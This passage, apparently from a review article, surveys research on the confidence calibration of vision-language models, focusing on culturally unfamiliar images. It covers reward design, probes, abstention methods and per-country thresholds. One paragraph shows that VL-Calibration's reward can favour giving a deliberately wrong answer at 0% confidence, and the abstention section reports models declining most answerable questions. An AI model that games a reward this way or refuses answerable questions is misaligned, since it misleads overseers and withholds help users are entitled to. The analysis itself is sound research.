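After the researchers subtracted this handicap, the local language had an advantage on cultural questions in 98% of cases. For example, models did worse in Chinese than in English on general questions (−0.44) but better on questions about China (+0.48), a knowledge gap of +0.92. Asking in the local language therefore makes a question harder to understand but the cultural knowledge easier to recall. Well-calibrated confidence would have to reflect both effects, but the study measured only accuracy.

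Language explains only a small part of the low scores on *MSQA*. Translating the questions into English raised the score from 21.1 to just 25.5, so the models scored low mainly because they lacked the facts.

A model's confidence may depend more on the language of a question than on the culture it concerns. *Calibrated to Whom?* (2026) examined a model called JEV, which answered survey questions about values while playing Saudi or American characters. JEV was less confident in Arabic, but playing a Saudi character lowered its confidence only slightly and inconsistently. Such questions have no right answer, so the result can't show whether the lower confidence was justified.

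The most direct evidence comes from *Beyond Calibration* (Kale, 2026), which tested GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in English and in Marathi, a language of western India. Kale asked each model for its confidence before it answered a question, then showed it its answer and asked how likely that answer was to be correct. The confidence stated beforehand was usually a poorer guide to correctness, but even the confidence stated afterwards stayed high when the model had made up its answer.

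In Kale's tests on English trivia, expected calibration error was 19.4 points for GPT-5.4 and 7.7 for Claude. Calibration was largely unchanged when the English questions were translated into Marathi, but it became substantially worse on 201 questions that native speakers had written from Marathi news reports. For these two models, the local questions therefore worsened calibration more than the change of language did.

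But the local questions are also more obscure than the trivia. English questions about council meetings in a small Ohio town might worsen calibration just as much. Kale also asked the local questions only in Marathi, so the results don't show whether the models would have been better calibrated on the same facts in English.

Results from the decision models suggest that obscurity may matter more than culture. Du and colleagues also tested these models on local exams from many countries, which are excluded from the tracking gap because the questions differ by language. The models got 79.8% of the local questions right, with an average ECE of 10.2 points, compared with 79.0% and 9.7 points on translated subject questions. The local questions were no harder, and the models' confidence was about as reliable as usual. But the local exams include ordinary school subjects as well as history and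 customs, so this is only a weak test of how models handle unfamiliar cultures.

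## Attempts to make confidence follow the evidence

Several teams have tried to make a vision-language model's confidence depend more closely on the image and the model's knowledge. Some retrain the model, while others read its internal states or adjust its confidence afterwards. Their results show what can make confidence respond to evidence. However, none of the teams below tested its method on a cultural or geodiverse benchmark, so it is unclear how well these methods would work on culturally unfamiliar images, such as a photograph of an Acehnese wedding.

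### Learning from damaged objects

To learn when to be unsure, a model needs training examples for which low confidence is the right response. In *Object-Level Verbalized Confidence Calibration in Vision-Language Models via Semantic Perturbation*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) made such examples by adding noise only to the object a question was about. They then trained models to state lower confidence the noisier the object was, from 100% for an object with no added noise to 0% for the noisiest ones.

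The method reduced overconfidence on POPE, a test of whether models report objects that are not in a picture. On POPE's adversarial version, ECE fell from 47.7 points to 39.5 for Qwen2-VL and from 18.5 to 12.9 for InternVL2. Adding noise to the whole picture instead did not help.

However, the target percentage depended only on how visible the object was. A sharp photograph of Acehnese dress would have a target of 100%, even if the model's training data had included no such dress. The method might help with photographs of dark kitchens, but it could make a model more overconfident about an unfamiliar object in plain view.

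### Separate scores for seeing and reasoning

A model can be wrong because it misread the picture or because it reasoned badly about what it saw, and a single percentage doesn't show which. Xiao, Xu and Gan (2026), in *VL-Calibration*, trained models to give a separate score for each. The model describes the image, reasons towards an answer, and then rates its visual confidence and its reasoning confidence from 0 to 10. The overall confidence is the harmonic mean of the two, after rescaling them to between 0 and 1:

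C = 2vr / (v + r)

Here v is visual confidence and r is reasoning confidence. The harmonic mean stays close to the lower score. If a model scores its description 0.2 and its reasoning 1.0, the overall confidence is 0.33, whereas an ordinary average would be 0.60.

The researchers used reinforcement learning, in which a model writes several responses to each question and training makes the ones with higher rewards more likely. Leaving out a small adjustment for individual words, the reward was:

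reward = A − 2(C − A)² − 0.4(v − s)²

A is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so the first term rewards accuracy. The second term rewards calibration, because if an answer has probability p of being right, the expected value of (C − A)² is p(1 − C)² + (1 − p)C², which is smallest when C equals p. A model that is right 70% of the time on some kind of question therefore does best by stating 70% confidence.

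The third term trains visual confidence. The training questions came with correct answers but not with correct descriptions, so the researchers needed an estimate, s, of how certain the model was about the image. They calculated it in three steps:

1. They hid 80% of the image and measured how much the model's probabilities for the words of its description changed. A large change suggests that the description depends on the picture.
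2. They measured the entropy of those probabilities with the full image. Low entropy means that the model put most of its probability on a few words.
3. They took the logarithm of the first number minus the logarithm of the second, and rescaled the result to between 0 and 1 by comparing it with the other responses in the same training batch.

As a check on the estimate, Gemini 3 Pro labeled 1,500 captions as correct or incorrect. The estimate separated the two groups with an AUROC of 74.6%, which is useful but far from perfect.

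This estimate has a weakness with unfamiliar images. A model that mistakes Acehnese dress for Minangkabau dress may rely heavily on the picture and generate its words with little uncertainty. Then s would be high, and the third term would reward high visual confidence in a wrong description. The second term would lower overall confidence because the answer was wrong, but only if the training questions included such pictures.

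The weights in the reward can also favor a deliberately wrong answer over the model's best guess. Suppose the best guess has a 30% chance of being right. If the model gives that guess and states 30%, the first two terms have an expected value of 0.30 − 2 × 0.21 = −0.12. If it gives an answer that is certain to be wrong and states 0%, their value is zero. The wrong answer scores higher on these terms whenever the best guess has less than a 50% chance of being right, which will often be the case with unfamiliar images. Average accuracy rose in the experiments, so this doesn't seem to have caused much trouble there.

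### Results on familiar and new questions

The training set was 12,000 questions from ViRL-39K, a collection of visual reasoning problems with many diagrams and charts. Averaged over 13 tests, the 4-billion-parameter version of Qwen3-VL improved from 51.6% accuracy to 72.7%, and its ECE fell from 42.1 points to 9.8. For the 8-billion version, accuracy rose from 61.0% to 76.1% and ECE fell from 40.1 to 7.1. (The paper's text gives 20.4 as the larger model's starting ECE, but its results for the 13 tests average 40.1.)

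Most of the gain in accuracy came from reinforcement learning in general. RLCR, an earlier method that trains a single confidence score, brought the smaller model to 70.4% accuracy and an ECE of 16.7 points. Asking for two scores without rewarding visual confidence only lowered the ECE to 16.4. The visual reward lowered it to 12.1, and the adjustment for individual words lowered it to 9.8.

The average also hides large differences between tests.

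| Test | Accuracy before and after | ECE before and after |
|---|---|---|
| New questions from the training collection | 62.0, then 81.6 | 62.2, then 2.6 |
| General-knowledge questions about photographs (A-OKVQA) | 83.6, then 87.5 | 2.2, then 1.7 |
| Exam questions in many subjects (MMMU-Pro) | 24.9, then 45.8 | 47.4, then 33.5 |

*The 4-billion-parameter model. Accuracy in percent, ECE in points.*

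The starting ECE of 62.2 points is hard to explain, because a model that is right 62% of the time and overconfident in every bin can have an ECE of at most 38 points. The original model may have been severely underconfident in many right answers, or the two figures may not cover the same responses. The comparison with other methods is more reliable, and the best of those methods had an ECE of 11.3 points on these questions.

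On the exam questions, ECE was still 33.5 points after training. If all of that is overconfidence, mean confidence was about 79%. Mean confidence on the new questions from the training collection was between 79% and 84%, although accuracy there was 36 points higher. The tracking gap would then be between +31 and +36 points, and the trained model's confidence would have hardly fallen on the harder exam questions. The larger model had a lower ECE on the exam questions, at 22.0 points.

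The method taught models to notice when an image was missing. When the researchers removed the images from a mathematics test, the smaller model's mean confidence fell from 92.6% to 69.8% before training and from 83.4% to 21.8% after it. But noticing that an image is missing is easier than noticing that it is unfamiliar. In a manual review of 1,000 answers, the most common cause of mistakes made with more than 40% confidence was the model misperceiving something or describing details that were not there.

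### Whether confidence depends on the description

A model can be well calibrated without checking its answers if it has learned how often it is right on each type of question. If it usually assigns 85% confidence to its answers about clothes, it will probably assign 85% to its answers about Acehnese dress too.

In September 2026, *The Mirage of Calibrated Confidence* tested whether this happened with VL-Calibration and several other methods. The researchers took correct responses to 18,295 questions. Each response contained a description of the image, a chain of reasoning and an answer. They put one error into one of these parts, such as a wrong colour or count in the description, and measured how much the model's confidence fell. In another test, they let the model write its own response, then blocked its access to the description and reasoning while it rated its confidence.

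| Model | ECE | Fall in confidence after an inserted error | Fall in confidence with its own text hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL 4B, original | 43.2 | 5.9 | 4.3 |
| Qwen3-VL 4B, VL-Calibration | 11.6 | 5.3 | −1.2 |
| Qwen3-VL 8B, original | 40.2 | 8.4 | 7.9 |
| Qwen3-VL 8B, VL-Calibration | 8.1 | 6.5 | −1.8 |

*Averages over ten tests, in points. Negative values mean that confidence rose.*

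VL-Calibration cut ECE by about three quarters or more, but it did not make confidence more sensitive to errors in the response. Hiding the model's own text slightly raised confidence, although the change for the smaller model was indistinguishable from zero. Of the three kinds of error, those in the image description affected confidence the least.

Confidence changed little in response to these errors, which is partly reasonable. When the researchers changed only the description, the final answer stayed correct, so a single score for the whole response could reasonably stay high. This reasoning doesn't apply to VL-Calibration's visual score, which is supposed to rate the description itself. Some errors were also hard to spot. Another model, asked which of two descriptions contained the error, chose correctly in 75.5% of a sample of pairs, where guessing would give 50%.

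The test with hidden text has a different limitation, which is that the model could still see the image, so its confidence may have come directly from the image instead of the description. This would be consistent with the sharp fall in confidence when Xiao and colleagues removed the images. The results show that confidence depends little on the model's description, but they do not show that it does not depend on the image.

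Even so, the finding is a serious problem for unfamiliar scenes. If a model describes an Acehnese headdress as a Minangkabau one, the description is wrong, but the reasoning that follows may be logical. The visual score was created to catch such errors and should fall when they occur, but on this evidence users can't rely on it to do so.

The same researchers tried VL-Calibration on more varied images, which are closer to cultural photographs than mathematics diagrams are. ECE for the smaller model rose from 20.0 to 22.3 points on GQA, a test about everyday scenes, and from 31.7 to 35.2 on MM-Vet, a test of mixed visual skills. ECE for the larger model fell from 33.8 to 24.6 on GQA and from 40.5 to 34.4 on MM-Vet. Both models' results are much worse than the averages on the mainly mathematical tests.

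### Failing to recognise and failing to know

A model may also describe an object correctly without recognizing it, or recognize it without knowing the fact the user asked for. In *Failing to See or Failing to Know?*, Vo, Vazhentsev and colleagues (2026) developed a way to separate these failures. They used questions about celebrities, landmarks, logos, paintings, plants and animals, and left out questions that a model could answer without the picture.

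The recognition check consists of four yes-or-no questions about what the picture shows. One question names the correct person or thing, and the other three name random alternatives of the same type, such as other mammals. A model passes only if it answers yes to the correct name and no to the three wrong ones. Random answers would pass about 6% of the time.

If a model passed but got the original question wrong, the researchers asked again with the name included. A model that fails on "What year was this actor born?" may correctly answer "What year was Tom Cruise born?", which shows that it knows the fact but can't retrieve it from the picture. If the model also got the second question wrong, the researchers counted the fact as unknown.

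Unknown facts were usually the largest group. They made up about 37% of questions on celebrities, landmarks, logos and paintings, and 51% to 64% of those on plants and animals, depending on the model. This fits the MMA-ASIA results, in which recognising the picture explained only a small part of the differences between countries.

The researchers then trained small classifiers, called probes, to predict these outcomes from a model's internal states after it had read the image and question but before it wrote anything. They scored the probes by the area under the precision-recall curve, where a perfect score is 100 and the chance score depends on how common each outcome is.

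| What the probe predicts | Score | Chance level | Share of the possible improvement over chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the model recognises the subject | 86.7 | 74.5 | 48% |
| Whether it will answer correctly, given that it recognises the subject | 62.7 | 29.6 | 47% |
| After a wrong answer, whether naming the subject would fix it | 53.5 | 49.8 | 7% |

*Averages over four open models, using the best probe for each task.*

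Probes of the model's internal states achieved about half of the possible improvement in predicting recognition and correct answers, but they could hardly distinguish facts the model lacked from facts it failed to retrieve. For predicting correct answers, the model's ordinary token confidence scored 30.0, practically chance, and a classifier trained on token probabilities scored 53.6. A model's internal states can therefore contain information about its likely mistakes that is absent from its usual confidence scores.

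Suppose a user shares a wedding photograph from Aceh that shows a bundle of leaves in a bowl of water. An elder uses the leaves to sprinkle the couple in a blessing called *peusijuek*. The user asks what the ritual's name means, and the right answer is roughly "cooling".

| What goes wrong | Passes the recognition check? | Right once the question names the ritual? | What would help |
|---|---|---|---|
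| The model takes the leaves for a table decoration | No | Not needed | The name of the ritual |
| It recognises the ritual but doesn't know what the name means | Yes | No | A source about the ritual |
| It knows the meaning but can't retrieve it from the picture | Yes | Yes | A question that includes the name |

Confidence in the answer should be low in all three cases, but the user needs different help in each. VL-Calibration's two scores don't correspond exactly to these cases. A model could write "green leaves in a bowl of water", correctly rate its confidence in that description 9 out of 10, and still fail to recognize that the leaves belong to a ritual. Its reasoning score would then have to reflect the uncertainty.

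The recognition check would also need harder alternatives for this kind of object. A model could pass by rejecting a Christmas wreath and two flower arrangements. It would be harder to reject *tepung tawar*, a Malay blessing in which people also sprinkle water with a bundle of leaves. The probes would need new training examples as well, because the probes for the later steps carried over less well than the recognition probes from famous people and places to plants and animals.

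Vo and colleagues used the predicted failures to choose what kind of help GPT-5 should give each model, such as naming the subject or supplying a fact. Accuracy rose by 31 to 39 points. Much of that gain may come from GPT-5's own knowledge, which could be much more limited for an Acehnese ritual than for a celebrity.

### Fewer wrong answers, more refusals

A model that can't estimate how likely it is to be right could at least decline more often. In April 2026, Madhusudhan, Yadav and Lacoste tested this in *Knowing When Not to Answer* with 2,079 questions about science images and long documents. They made nearly half of the questions unanswerable, for example by masking part of an image or adding a contradiction. They then tried either warning the models that wrong answers would have serious consequences or having a second copy of the model check each answer and replace doubtful ones with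 "I don't know".

| Claude Sonnet 4.5 on science images | Answerable: right | Answerable: declined | Answerable: wrong | Unanswerable: declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal instructions | 61 | 0 | 39 | 1 |
| Warning about wrong answers | 60 | 5 | 36 | 42 |
| Second copy checks the answer | 38 | 50 | 12 | 83 |

*Percent, rounded. The columns for declined and wrong answers to answerable questions follow from the published rates.*

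Claude almost never declined to answer under normal instructions. The warning made it decline 42% of the unanswerable questions while losing very few right answers, which suggests that it could partly distinguish doubtful questions from others. Having a second copy check the answers prevented far more errors but also removed over a third of the right answers.

For unfamiliar photographs, the results on answerable questions matter most, because a question about Acehnese dress, for example, has an answer that people in Aceh know even if the model doesn't. For every 100 answerable questions, the second copy replaced about 27 wrong answers and 23 right ones. Of the answers it rejected, 55% were wrong, compared with 39% if it had rejected answers at random, so it was only moderately good at choosing which ones to reject.

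Models also declined to answer more often when the problem was in the question than when it was in the image. With the warning and step-by-step reasoning, Claude declined 78.5% of questions that made no sense or asked for information the image couldn't provide, but only 26.2% of questions whose images were missing essential parts.

In *Dr. No*, Hasanov, Renzulli and colleagues (November 2026) instead changed the model's internal activity. They used a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks this activity into many separate features. Some features were more active when LLaVA 1.6, a small open model, correctly declined to answer, and others were more active when it answered correctly. Before the model began its answer, they strengthened three of the features linked to declining and weakened three of those linked to answering correctly.

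On a test of ordinary visual questions, this method raised the share of unanswerable questions the model declined from 33.2% to 50.3%, but accuracy on answerable ones fell from 37.5% to 31.5%. Its advantage over existing methods was small. Asking the model whether its answer was true, and rejecting doubtful answers, led to 48.5% of unanswerable questions being declined and 30.4% accuracy on answerable ones. When simply instructed to decline if unsure, the model declined 93.8% of the unanswerable questions but got only 6.1% of the answerable ones right.

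The steering method was weakest when the right option was missing from a multiple-choice list. With steering, the model both answered the complete question correctly and declined to answer once the right option was removed in 30.2% of cases, compared with 41.3% for a simple threshold on token probabilities. This weakness matters for cultural images because the right option may be missing there too, as when a question about dress in a photograph from Aceh offers only Javanese, Balinese and Minangkabau as answers.

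Hasanov and colleagues warn that steering is likely to have uneven effects on inputs unlike those they used to find the features, such as low-resource languages. They did not test how refusals would vary across groups of people, languages or kinds of images. The same uncertainty applies to the science images and documents in the April study.

### One threshold for every country

A developer who can't retrain a model can still correct its confidence afterwards and reject answers whose confidence falls below a threshold. Dang and colleagues combine token confidence with stated confidence. Their formula also uses how closely the two agree, how far the most likely option is ahead of the next, and how strongly the model concentrates its probability on a few options. An increase in any of these measures never lowers the estimated chance that the answer is right. A final shift makes mean confidence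 equal to overall accuracy.

The method lowered GPT-4o's ECE on MMStar, a general image test, to 7.7 points, compared with 21.7 for the better of the two original measures. But AUROC fell slightly, from 74.0% to 72.9%. Like temperature scaling, the method mainly corrects the level of confidence. The researchers tested it on six general and academic benchmarks, none of them cultural.

Suppose a developer uses one correction and one threshold everywhere for a model that states only three levels of confidence. The model answers 1,000 questions about photographs from a familiar country and 1,000 about photographs from an unfamiliar one.

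| Stated confidence | Familiar country: answers, right | Unfamiliar country: answers, right |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 700, of which 665 | 500, of which 325 |
| 75% | 200, of which 150 | 300, of which 135 |
| 45% | 100, of which 45 | 200, of which 50 |
| All answers | 86% right, 86% mean confidence | 51% right, 79% mean confidence |

The model is perfectly calibrated for the familiar country and 28 points overconfident for the unfamiliar one. If the developer accepts answers with at least 90% confidence, 5% of the accepted answers for the familiar country are wrong, compared with 35% for the unfamiliar one.

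Matching mean confidence to overall accuracy doesn't solve this. Across both countries, accuracy is 68.5% and mean confidence is 82.5%. Shifting the confidence of every answer by the same amount, as in the last step of the fusion method, turns the three levels into about 87%, 52% and 23%. The average is now correct, but the model is about 12 points underconfident for the familiar country and 12 points overconfident for the unfamiliar one. The shift doesn't change how the answers rank, so a threshold of 85% accepts the same correct and incorrect answers as before.

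A higher threshold for the unfamiliar country wouldn't help either, because only 65% of the model's most confident answers there are right. The developer would have to improve the ranking of answers by confidence or have the model decline every question about that country.

Suppose a better method calibrates the model for the unfamiliar country too, without changing its accuracy. The model's confidence might then be 95% for 120 answers, 75% for 280 and 31% for 600. The next table compares the results at the original 90% threshold.

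| Photographs | Answers accepted | Wrong among them | Questions declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar country | 700 | 35 (5%) | 30% |
| Unfamiliar country, overconfident model | 500 | 175 (35%) | 50% |
| Unfamiliar country, calibrated model | 120 | 6 (5%) | 88% |

Calibration makes accepted answers equally reliable for both countries by replacing confident errors with refusals, but the model then declines 88% of questions about the unfamiliar country. Du and colleagues found a milder version of this tradeoff when they set a separate threshold for Tamil text.

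The developer could lower the threshold to 75% for the unfamiliar country. The model would then answer 400 questions instead of 120, but 76 of the 400 answers (19%) would be wrong. Whether that is better depends on the use. A traveller curious about a costume may prefer a doubtful answer to none, while a museum writing permanent labels may not.

Separate thresholds also require labelled photographs from each country and a way to tell which country's threshold applies. The user's location is unreliable for this, since someone from Ohio may photograph a wedding in Aceh and ask about it after flying home.
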